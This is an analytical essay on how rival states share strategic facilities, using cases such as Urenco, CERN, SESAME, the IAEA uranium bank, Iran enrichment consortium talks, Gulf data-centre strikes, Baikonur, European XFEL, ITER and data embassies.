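
Dividing a facility is cheapest when it consists of many small, identical units. Engineers often estimate that the cost of a plant rises with its size raised to some power $a$. If one large plant costs $C$, then $n$ equal plants with the same total capacity cost

$$n\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{a}C=n^{1-a}\,C$$

For chemical plants, a common rule of thumb is that $a$ is about 0.6. For a plant made of repeated units it could be closer to 1, because doubling the capacity means buying nearly twice as many machines. The table compares 0.6 with an illustrative value of 0.9:

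| Number of equal plants | Total cost if $a$ = 0.6 | Total cost if $a$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.15 |

Three plants instead of one would cost 55% more in the first case but only 12% more in the second. Centrifuge enrichment is closer to the second case. Eurodif, a French-led partnership founded a few years after Urenco, built a single plant in France. It used gaseous diffusion, an older method that favours very large installations. ITER is the extreme case because a tokamak must be complete to produce fusion.

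Staff costs depend less on the technology. Suppose each site needs 200 people for security, safety and administration, and production needs another 600 in total. One site would employ 800 people and three would employ 1,200. The extra 400 jobs may appeal to the host governments, but all the owners have to pay for them. Divided projects also need people to coordinate the sites. The European Union will face the same cost if it spreads an AI gigafactory across several countries.

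For a project to survive a quarrel, its parts must also be useful on their own. If a member leaves Urenco or the SKA, the others can still enrich uranium or observe the sky, but ELDO's Europa rocket could not have flown without the British first stage.

### The theft of centrifuge designs

Sharing work among several countries also gives more people access to sensitive knowledge. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent more than two weeks at the Almelo site, where he helped translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon took charge of its enrichment programme, which built centrifuges from the designs he had copied. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

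In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons. The Treaty of Almelo bound the governments to detailed security rules and a promise not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, but these could not make up for lax checks at a subcontractor.

Dividing Urenco's plants was only part of the problem, since Khan could have stolen Dutch designs from a purely Dutch project. Because the partners shared their research, a weakness in the Netherlands also exposed German technology. If each of three sites had an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a given decade, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14% ($1-0.95^3$). When every site holds all the partners' designs, a leak at any one site can reveal all those designs.

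Urenco later found a way to let a country host centrifuges without learning how to make them. It supplies the machines to the American plant as a "black box". France obtained centrifuges on similar terms, although a treaty published by the UK Government also made the French company Areva a partner in the business that manufactures them. A black box keeps the host dependent on the supplier for replacements, but it does not stop the host from using the machines already installed.

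If rivals divide a strategic facility so that each has a plant, both get the protection that the 1946 consultants wanted. The main difficulty is that each also has a plant it could seize, and a rival that lacked the technology before the partnership may acquire it by hosting.

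## Placing the facility in a neutral country

A neutral host is a country that the rival members regard as allied with none of them. If it hosts the facility, no rival can seize the site simply by sending in its own police, and all of them can post staff there. In the earlier example with states A, B and N, N offered the least for the facility but was the best host because placing it there harmed nobody.

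Legal neutrality is a poor guide to which hosts the members will accept. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state stays out of other states' wars and keeps their armies off its territory. Switzerland has committed itself to this permanently. Jordan is a close partner of the United States, yet Israel and Iran both belong to a laboratory there. The United States helped pay for a uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, which belongs to a military alliance led by Russia.

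### CERN's choice of Geneva

According to CERN, the states planning the laboratory invited governments in May 1952 to offer sites by the end of July. Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland responded. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the laboratory in Copenhagen. France proposed Longjumeau, near Paris, and the Dutch proposed the area around Arnhem, which the war had devastated.

The planners' site criteria seemed written to fit Geneva, according to Nikhef (2024), the Dutch institute for particle physics. But delegates still argued about the site at a four-day meeting in Amsterdam, which the Dutch representative Jan Bannier later called an "amazing battle". Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1952) reported that they chose Geneva on 6 October. CERN's *Where to build?* credits the city's central location, Switzerland's neutrality during the war and the international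 organisations already there. Copenhagen hosted the theoretical work while CERN prepared the Geneva site.

CERN's location in Switzerland is weak evidence that neutrality can settle a contest between rivals. Denmark, France and the Netherlands, which also offered sites, were NATO allies, so none had much to fear from another hosting the laboratory. Neutrality probably mattered more to Sweden and Yugoslavia, founding members that belonged to no alliance. CERN also does no military work and publishes its results, so controlling the site would give a state little advantage.

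Some people in Geneva worried that CERN would threaten Swiss neutrality. Local communists forced a referendum in the canton on whether a dozen states could build the laboratory there, arguing that an atomic laboratory could make the city a target. In June 1953, voters backed the laboratory by 16,539 to 7,332, or 69%.

### SESAME: a shared laboratory in Jordan

SESAME is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays for studying materials, proteins and archaeological finds. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus.

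Seven members of SESAME's interim council offered sites: Armenia, Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Oman, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. The council met at CERN in April 2000, discussed the bids' technical, political and financial merits, and held a series of votes. Egypt and Iran withdrew before the last round. Jordan won by a large majority and Armenia came second, according to CERN Courier's *Jordan is first choice for SESAME synchrotron site* (2000).

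One of the main conditions for hosting the centre was that scientists from anywhere in the world must have access to it (Einfeld, 2004). Jordan could meet this condition more easily than most of the other bidders because it had made peace with Israel in 1994 and had relations with Iran. It also provided the land and the building. The site is about 30 kilometres from the main crossing to the West Bank, so Palestinian and Israeli scientists can reach it by road.

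SESAME still had money problems after the agreement on a host. It opened to users only in May 2017, 17 years after the vote. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each promised $5 million towards construction, but sanctions on Iranian banks delayed Iran's payment. Other members have been late with their annual dues. Outside donors filled part of the gap. Germany donated parts of a retired synchrotron, and the European Union paid for magnets.

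Violence between members has also affected the project. In 2010 assassins in Tehran killed Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, two Iranian physicists who had taken part in SESAME. Iran blamed Israel but remained a member. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel advised its citizens to leave Jordan. A host that admits every member's scientists still cannot protect them at home or make their governments let them travel.

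SESAME has survived all this even though its members include Israel and Iran. But it is a research centre with little military value, so its members have less reason to fight over it than they would over a uranium plant.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Countries that buy reactor fuel from abroad may worry that suppliers will cut them off for political reasons. In December 2010 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the material for ordinary reactor fuel. The reserve, known as the LEU Bank, can hold 90 tonnes, which the IAEA says is enough to power a large city for three years.

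A state can draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances prevent it from buying fuel on the market or from another government. It must comply with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens its nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. It also needs the agency's consent to enrich the uranium further or pass it on, as AsiaNews (2015) reported.

Kazakhstan offered to host the bank in July 2011, after the IAEA asked for expressions of interest. It had several qualifications:

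- It had given up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union.
- It had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the stricter Additional Protocol, the IAEA notes.
- Its Ulba plant in the city of Oskemen had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years, according to NS Energy.

According to The Moscow Times (2015), the offer was also part of the government's wider effort to raise the country's international profile, which included a bid for the 2022 Winter Olympics that narrowly failed.

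Representatives of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council attended the signing of the host agreement in August 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. Donors contributed $150 million despite Kazakhstan's alliance with Russia. They included the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation.

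The IAEA owns the uranium, but Kazakhstan operates the store and is responsible for its safety and security. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the agency signed transit agreements with Russia and China, and separate transport contracts with a Kazakh and a Russian company, The Times of Central Asia reported. The first delivery, from the French company Orano, arrived in October 2019 after crossing Russia by rail.

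If Russia and China both refused transit, the IAEA could not easily deliver the uranium in its bank. Kazakhstan sends some of its own uranium west across the Caspian Sea, but that route passes through still more countries. A political crisis that cuts off a buyer's normal supplier may also block deliveries from the bank.

The bank was easy to place partly because it would be of little use to a host that seized it. Its uranium is enriched to less than 5%, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant that could raise it to the level needed for bombs. Russia could reach the site more easily than any other major power, but it already has far more enriched uranium than the bank holds.

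### Germany's plan for an IAEA-run territory

In 2007 Germany proposed the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project to the IAEA's members. A host state would hand over administration of a small area to the agency, and a group of states or companies would pay for an enrichment plant there and own it. A supplier would provide the centrifuges as a "black box", as Urenco does for its American plant. The IAEA would license the plant and control exports according to rules fixed in advance.

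The plan lapsed because no state committed land and no investors committed money. A new enrichment plant costs billions of dollars, and existing suppliers had enough capacity to meet demand. Many developing countries also distrusted international fuel schemes, which they thought richer states might later use to argue against letting them enrich uranium themselves. The IAEA would also have needed powers it had never exercised, since it inspects plants but does not govern territory or license industry.

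Cheaper ways to guarantee supply soon appeared. In 2010 Russia agreed to keep a reserve of fuel at Angarsk in Siberia for the IAEA's members, and the agency's board approved the LEU Bank. A state that mainly feared losing its fuel supply could now get some protection without a new plant.

Making the site international territory would also have left it as physically exposed as before. The host would have given up legal authority over the area, but its police and army would still have been just outside the fence. The American consultants had recognised this problem in 1946.

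### Where to enrich uranium for Iran

The idea of a shared enrichment plant came up again in 2025, during talks between the United States and Iran. The United States wanted no enrichment on Iranian soil, and Iran insisted on continuing it. A plant owned by several countries in the region seemed to offer a compromise.

On 11 May, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested an enrichment consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The Arms Control Association noted that the United States denied discussing such a venture and that it was unclear whether the two Gulf states would support one.

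By the end of May, the United States had adopted a version of the idea. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) reported that Oman had raised it and that the United States wanted the plant outside Iran. The written proposal did not clearly specify a location. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) quoted a senior Iranian official's reply that a consortium inside Iran "may warrant consideration" but that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail".

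Vague wording might have let both governments claim success. Axios pointed out that Washington could say Iran was not enriching uranium, since a wider group would oversee the work, while Tehran could say enrichment continued. For a time, Iran would have limited enrichment at its above-ground plants to the level needed for reactor fuel and shut down its underground ones.

But the ambiguity could only have been temporary. The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* reports that the American plan would have required Iran to stop all enrichment in the country once it began to receive the promised benefits, such as help with new reactors. The consortium's plant would then have replaced Iran's own plants.

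Omani and Saudi officials suggested putting the plant on an island in the Gulf. According to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabian and Omani officials propose nuclear facilities for Iran*, Iran might have accepted the consortium but pushed for one of its own islands. That would not have suited Washington, because the plant would still have been on Iranian soil. Sinaiee (2025) reported in *Island vibes?* that on 4 June Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal and said that halting enrichment inside the country was "out of the question".

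A neutral site works best when each rival mainly wants to keep the facility away from the other. Iran, however, wanted the plant at home to keep its skills and avoid depending on foreigners for fuel. It had once owned part of a French enrichment plant but received no uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. A plant in neutral Oman would therefore have met the main American demand but not Iran's.

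Nine days after Khamenei's speech, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined in later that month. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued that a consortium had become the most compelling option for everyone. Iran had less capacity to give up, but it also had a new reason to distrust any arrangement that relied on American goodwill.

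The location of enrichment was still in dispute in February 2026. After talks in Geneva that month, a senior American official told Axios (*Trump's Iran options*, 2026) that President Trump's position was "zero enrichment" on Iranian soil, though the official left some room for a token amount. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again at the end of the month.

In the autumn, reported negotiations focused more on the uranium Iran already had than on a shared plant. The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. In September, Iran offered to dilute highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party, according to sources cited in *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026). By 21 November, Araghchi was open to an agreement only if the material stayed in Iran, according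 to *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (El Plural, 2026). *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (RFE/RL) reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has also refused to send it abroad.

In early November, the Associated Press' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026) described a Qatari proposal for a two-day exchange to get talks started. The United States would lift its blockade of Iranian ports and release some frozen money. Iran would admit IAEA inspectors to the bombed sites and, on the second day, reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Talks on the uranium and the rest of the nuclear programme would follow. A consortium could come up in those talks, but the exchange does not include one.

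Neither government has accepted Qatar's plan. Iran sent a nuclear proposal of its own through Qatar but wanted the United States to meet seven demands before discussing it, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). The IAEA has become "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has not let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An agreement on a shared plant would have to cover that site too, or Iran could join the consortium and still enrich uranium on its own.

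### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

A country weak enough not to alarm either rival may also be too weak to protect the facility. In February 2014 a hijacked Ethiopian airliner landed at Geneva airport, a few kilometres from CERN. Italian and French fighters had escorted it because the Swiss air force then kept jets on alert only during office hours. Switzerland has since introduced round-the-clock cover, but it still has powerful neighbours and no allies obliged to defend it.

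The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026 give a better idea of what an undefended or poorly defended site could suffer. In Bahrain, a drone strike near Amazon's facility was enough to damage it. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from fire-fighting caused further harm.

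In April the conflict disrupted a second group of Amazon facilities in Bahrain, and the company's whole Bahrain region went offline. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in that region, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Amazon was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

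Iran's own claims need more caution. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that in July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles. Amazon's region there had been offline since April, so the company's later announcement of permanent losses does not confirm that the July strike caused them.

Amazon had spread its facilities among separate zones so that one accident would not stop the service, but a war can hit all of them at once. If each of three sites has a 10% chance of destruction and the dangers are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. It rises to nearly 10% if the main danger is a single war that would destroy all three. Spreading a facility within a small country therefore gives much less protection than keeping a copy of the data in another country.

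These strikes are good evidence that data centres are fragile, but weaker evidence about how safe a neutral host would be, because Bahrain and the UAE both have American military bases and the data centres belonged to an American company. But a host on good terms with both sides may not be safe either. Qatar was already a mediator in June 2025 when Iran fired missiles at the American air base there. A neutral host would be safer if it kept the rivals' forces, and perhaps their most valuable private facilities, off its territory.

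Investors have noticed the danger. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI planned to take 20% of a huge computing complex in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by mid-September, though the war may not be the only reason. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE is considering underground data centres. These could survive more attacks but would still need outside power and network connections.

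### Dependence on neighbours

CERN gets most of its electricity from France. When energy became scarce and expensive in Europe in 2022, the laboratory ended its year of experiments two weeks early and planned to run its accelerators for less time in 2023. France, which is a member of CERN and now hosts part of the site, did not use the power supply as a threat. A hostile neighbour could do far more damage by restricting the supply, without using military force.

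High electricity prices in Jordan made the SESAME synchrotron expensive to run, so it opened its own solar plant in 2019 with European money. A laboratory of that size can do this fairly cheaply, but a large data centre or enrichment plant needs much more power. Members of such a facility have to consider who controls the host's grid, fuel imports and cables, as well as who governs the host.

### Hosts that change their alignment

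A rival state may stop accepting the host country as neutral while the facility is still in use. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and four days later Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions. The law of neutrality does not forbid such sanctions, and Switzerland continued to observe that law strictly enough to stop Germany from sending Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. Russia nevertheless put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly countries. In August 2022 it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral.

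A neutral host offers little protection to a state that the other members want to expel. CERN's members did more than Switzerland to exclude Russia from the laboratory. The CERN Council, where Switzerland has one vote, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. If Russia had owned half of a strategic plant in Geneva, it would have had to worry about its staff, its bank accounts and its access to the site.

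Other hosts have changed more than Switzerland. Sweden belonged to no military alliance when construction of the European Spallation Source began in 2014, and it joined NATO ten years later. Jordan shot down Iranian drones on their way to Israel in April 2024 and described this as self-defence. Iran stayed in SESAME, the shared facility in Jordan, but it might have reacted differently if the facility had been an enrichment plant.

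### What the neutral host gains

Hosting also strengthens the neutral state's bargaining position. Before construction, it has to compete with other possible hosts. SESAME's council could have turned to Armenia, its second choice, if Jordan had asked for too much. Once the facility is built, the members would have to pay to move it, so the host could demand higher charges or other favours worth nearly as much as the move would cost before the members would be better off leaving.

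The rivals may also come to fear the host itself, and even a small loss of security can cancel the advantage of a neutral host. In the example with A, B and N, the total gain is 30 if N hosts and 20 if A does, assuming that N's hosting harms nobody. If it reduces A's and B's security by more than 5 each, the total is again higher with A as host, although B would still need 70 in compensation.

A neutral host may itself want nuclear weapons. In July 1958, four years after construction of CERN began, the Swiss government declared that its army should have them, and officials did not close the last body planning for them until 1988. CERN had no part in this, and Switzerland never built a bomb. But if the shared facility in Geneva had been an enrichment plant, the member states would have had to guard it against Switzerland.

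## What a host can do to its partners, and what treaties forbid

A host can keep its partners from using a shared facility without using soldiers. Courts, bailiffs and sanctions did this in disputes over a French uranium plant, a Kazakh spaceport and a German laser. The partners lost more of their use of the facilities than of their legal rights.

### Eurodif: Iran recovered money but no uranium

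In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build an enrichment plant for Eurodif, the French-led partnership, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. Iran also owned 40% of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. This gave Iran an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif.

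Only France had access to the technology, and French law alone governed how the plant ran. Arms Control Today counts this as an advantage for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but adds that partners who know little about the technology may struggle to judge proposed investments.

The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first, and his government started the dispute by cancelling the agreement and stopping its payments. Iran demanded its loan back with interest, while France argued that Iran owed money for the enrichment it had ordered and then cancelled.

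Eurodif and Sofidif asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments due to Iran. A foreign state's property is normally immune from such orders. In April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal lifted the freeze, according to vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. The judges accepted that the loan had financed a commercial plant, but reasoned that the money would become ordinary public funds once repaid. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that ruling in March 1984. It held that a state can lose immunity for an asset it had assigned to the commercial activity that gave rise to the claim. A host's courts may therefore be able to freeze repayments owed to a non-host that lent money to a shared plant.

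The two governments then turned from the courts to diplomacy. By November 1986 they had initialled an agreement on the loan, and French officials hoped that Iran would help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. The agreement involved a partial repayment of $330 million. In May 1987 Iran's parliament approved international arbitration over the loan, MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987) reported.

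A final accord was nearly ready in July 1991 when Iran asked for enriched uranium, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and kept its indirect stake. But according to a French text reposted by Akhbarboom, the 1991 accords gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take uranium. Sofidif could take part in Eurodif's supervisory board and collect dividends.

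Iran also lost money after inflation. American consumer prices in 1991 were about 2.8 times their 1974 level, so $1.6 billion in 1991 bought what roughly $580 million had bought when the Shah made the loan. Iran's loss was somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because it received part of the money before 1991.

Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich uranium at home. France can fairly answer that Iran broke the contract first. Even so, after Iran changed its mind about nuclear power following its revolution, it still owned part of Eurodif's enrichment plant but could not get fuel from it.

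### Baikonur: a debt and a visit from the bailiffs

The Soviet Union built the Baikonur spaceport in 1955. When the union broke up, the site was in newly independent Kazakhstan, and Russia now rents it for $115 million a year under a lease that runs to 2050.

The 2023 dispute began over an environmental study. Kazakhstan and Russia jointly own Baiterek, a company they founded in 2005 to replace Proton rockets, which use highly toxic fuel, with cleaner ones. La Prensa Latina's *Kazakhstan seizes property of Russian space company for unpaid debt* reports that Baiterek wanted a refund for the study because TsENKI, the Russian company that operates launch facilities at Baikonur, had never carried it out. The study concerned the planned Soyuz-5 rocket, according to Orda.kz's *Debts or Incorrect Behaviour*.

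A court at Astana's international financial centre ruled for Baiterek in 2022. TsENKI, the Russian operator of the Baikonur cosmodrome, apparently did not pay the debt of about $29 million, as The Diplomat (2023) reported. In March 2023 Kazakh bailiffs impounded TsENKI's property, barred it from moving assets abroad and ordered its head to stay in the country, according to RFE/RL's *Kazakhstan Impounds Property Of Russian Cosmodrome Operator In Baikonur*.

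Russia kept its lease on Baikonur and went on launching rockets there, though some commentators had expected it to leave. Bagdat Musin, the Kazakh minister responsible for space, said that the case concerned TsENKI and not the whole spaceport. TsENKI, a Russian company, could still argue its case in Astana, and bne IntelliNews reported Musin's view that the proceedings should continue in the court there.

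Relations between the two countries were tense after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so politics may have influenced how firmly Kazakhstan enforced the debt. But the claim was an ordinary commercial one, worth about a quarter of a year's rent. Both sides also had good reasons to contain the dispute, because Kazakhstan wanted the rent and Russia launched all its astronauts from Baikonur. A host with less to lose could use the same legal steps to immobilise a partner's equipment for much longer.

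### European XFEL: a shareholder without access

The European XFEL is an X-ray laser in a 3.4-kilometre tunnel that starts in Hamburg. Its flashes are short enough to film chemical reactions. Germany, Russia and other European states agreed to build it under a treaty, the United Nations' *Convention concerning the construction and operation of a European X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2009). A German limited company owns it. Germany holds 57% of the company and Russia's Kurchatov Institute holds 26%.

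T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons* puts the construction budget of the European XFEL at €1.3 billion and Russia's contribution at 27%, or about €350 million. On 22 March 2022, a month after the invasion of Ukraine, the company that runs the facility announced that it was ending cooperation with Russian organisations and would take no new applications from them. Because of EU sanctions, scientists at Russian institutions cannot take part in experiments, but Russians who work for institutions elsewhere still can.

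Russia received no compensation for the lost access. The company's spokesman, Bernd Ebeling, told T-invariant that shareholders do not pay for time on the laser, which reviewers award free of charge to the best proposals. By this argument, Russia had no guaranteed share to lose. The argument makes legal sense, but few governments would pay €350 million for a machine their own scientists could not use. Russia's share of the running costs did fall to about 17%, because since 2024 the formula has taken account of how much each country uses the laser.

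The Kurchatov Institute also kept its vote. European XFEL's *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*, the company's annual management report, confirms that shareholders' meetings continue without restriction and that important decisions still go to all 13 shareholders. The institute's 26% stake is normally enough to block changes to the company's articles, which under German law require three quarters of the votes. Spain's entry as a shareholder also needs ratification by all the other countries, so Russia could hold it up. However, Spain signed its accession protocol in 2011, so most of the delay is unrelated to the war.

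European XFEL's *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2023* shows that Russia continued to pay after its institutions lost access. The payment for 2024 was then held up because the Kurchatov Institute used Gazprombank, which came under American sanctions late that year. The company's lawyers found the transfer legal under European law, but banks were wary of it. The 2024 accounts include a write-down of money owed by an unnamed shareholder, which raised other operating expenses by €25.9 million. The debtor is almost certainly Russia, since its 17% share of that year's €150 million budget would be €25.5 million. A third country's sanctions had therefore blocked a payment that both the host and the excluded member wanted made.

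In August 2026 European XFEL still listed Russia's Kurchatov Institute among its shareholders. Another German laboratory, the accelerator centre FAIR in Darmstadt, cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers, but the Russian state company Rosatom remains a shareholder. According to FAIR, independent lawyers found no grounds in international or company law for excluding Rosatom.

ITER shows that a partnership's legal form affects how its members can be treated. Russia was still taking part in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). ITER's rules do not allow members to expel one another, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. ITER is also an international organisation with legal immunities, while the XFEL company is a German firm that must apply EU sanctions. The law is probably not the only reason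 Russia stayed in ITER, because in 2022 the project still needed Russian parts, whereas the XFEL was already running when it turned Russian users away.

### The clauses of a host-state agreement

A host-state agreement is a treaty between a host and the organisation that owns the facility. France signed one with ITER in 2007, and Kazakhstan signed one with the IAEA in 2015 for the uranium bank. Both build on broader treaties. ITER's members set out their main rights and duties in 2006, and the IAEA has had a general agreement on its privileges and immunities since 1959.

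The best-known protection is that the organisation's premises are inviolable. French police may not enter ITER's buildings without the Director-General's consent. But ITER also promised to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation and the environment, so France's nuclear inspectors may inspect the site. In January 2022 the French regulator refused to let ITER go ahead with assembling the reactor. Its concerns included radiation shielding, the weight on the floor beneath the reactor, and badly aligned surfaces on sections of the vacuum vessel. ITER did find that those sections needed repair. A host with worse motives could use the same power to stop a shared facility, and its partners would have to prove that the safety concerns were a pretext.

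Kazakhstan runs the storage facility at the uranium bank, so the protection has to cover the IAEA's property. Under the 1959 agreement, that property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, wherever it is and whoever holds it.

Immunity from courts prevents a creditor from acting against an international organisation as Baiterek did against TsENKI. ITER is immune from lawsuits and seizure in France, with limited exceptions such as claims over road accidents involving its vehicles. The IAEA's property has similar protection unless the agency waives it. This immunity does not cover the states that fund the organisation, so a host's courts could still freeze a member state's own bank account, and sanctions could block its payments.

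Members also need their staff on site, especially if they do not trust the host to report honestly. France must help ITER's staff, visiting experts and members' representatives enter, live in and leave the country, whichever member they come from. This duty would have helped Russian users of the XFEL. But it is hard to enforce against small obstructions, because a host that delays one member's visas can blame paperwork. A shared strategic facility would do better to set a deadline for visas and keep enough staff from each member on site at all times, so that one refusal does not leave a member without observers.

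ITER's members listed what the host must supply in an annex to their 2006 agreement, including cooling water, up to 500 megawatts of electricity for short pulses, and another 120 megawatts of continuous power. Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and staff at the uranium store. The IAEA could tolerate a power cut there because storing uranium in sealed cylinders takes little electricity. ITER could not run experiments without power, and a computing centre would stop within minutes of its backup supply running out.

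Every such agreement has to assign responsibility for security, and the host nearly always handles security outside the fence, as Kazakhstan does at the uranium bank. This arrangement protects the site from thieves and terrorists but not from the host itself.

Disputes about the ITER agreement go to consultation, mediation or another procedure that the parties agree on, such as arbitration. A member that expects to lose can therefore refuse to arbitrate. The IAEA's 1959 agreement is stricter. If the agency and a state disagree about the agency's immunities, the agency can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, and both sides must accept that opinion as decisive.

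The rules on leaving differ most, because some property is easier to move. Any ITER member except the host has been able to withdraw since 2017, ten years after the agreement took effect. A member that withdraws must still pay its full share of construction and has no right to take its magnets home. Once ITER's experiments end, the organisation will give France the site and a fund for dismantling it. The uranium bank's stock fits into about 60 cylinders, which the IAEA could ship elsewhere if Kazakhstan and its neighbours let them pass. Data are even easier to move, because the owner can keep a copy in another country before any dispute begins.

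### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that holds a state's data abroad with some of an embassy's legal protections. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a host may not enter an embassy without consent, and must respect its archives even if the two countries go to war. But servers in a rented hall are not clearly part of an embassy, so states that want this protection for them need a separate treaty.

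Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement in June 2017. Estonia runs most of its government online and had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, so it wanted to be able to keep governing if it lost its own data centres, or even its territory. Luxembourg provides space in a government-owned data centre at Betzdorf. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without permission, and they may not search or seize the equipment. Estonia keeps copies of ten important databases there, including its population, land and business registers. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

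Estonia's risk is small because Betzdorf holds a backup. If Luxembourg broke the treaty, Estonia would lose a copy of its records but could keep working from the originals. Luxembourg is also an ally in the EU and NATO with no obvious reason to interfere. The agreement is a good legal model, but it has never been tested against the kind of hostility rivals would have to plan for.

Saudi Arabia wants to extend the idea to commercial AI. At Davos in January 2025, its finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, presented a plan for "data center embassies", and the kingdom then published a draft Global AI Hub Law. Tayara writes in *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model* that no other G20 country had published such a comprehensive legal framework.

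The Saudi draft describes three arrangements. A foreign government could run a data centre for its own use, an operator could run one under a foreign country's law, or a cloud company could let customers' data fall under the law of a chosen foreign state. The first two would need agreements with the Saudi government. The draft was still in public consultation when Tayara wrote in 2025, and a draft gives foreign governments no rights. A state that wanted protection would have to rely on the final text and its own treaty with Saudi Arabia.

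Even a good treaty with Saudi Arabia would bind only the Saudis, and would not deter an outside attacker such as Iran.

In January 2026 the World Economic Forum announced work on a common framework for what it calls digital embassies. Alexandre Fasel, a senior Swiss diplomat, compared it to a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" that would save each pair of countries from starting from scratch, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). Fasel also promoted Switzerland as a host, citing its neutrality and stability. The Forum planned to present a draft in Jeddah in April 2026 and then consult on it for a year. The Forum cannot make law, so any framework would be a template for governments to adopt in their own treaties.

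In *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* (2026), Li, who leads the Forum's AI centre, and Mueller suggest that such treaties settle in advance which country's law applies if laws conflict or the host invokes emergency powers, who may physically enter the building, and how a user can check the protections and leave the arrangement. They concede that shared infrastructure is not automatically cheaper or safer than building at home.

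They also point out that AI requires rules on where data are processed as well as where they are stored. This is a harder problem than Estonia's, because a government can encrypt a stored database and keep the key at home, which makes a stolen copy nearly useless, but a chip normally has to work on decrypted data. Special hardware can shield the data during processing, but the owner then has to trust that nobody with access to the machine can defeat it.

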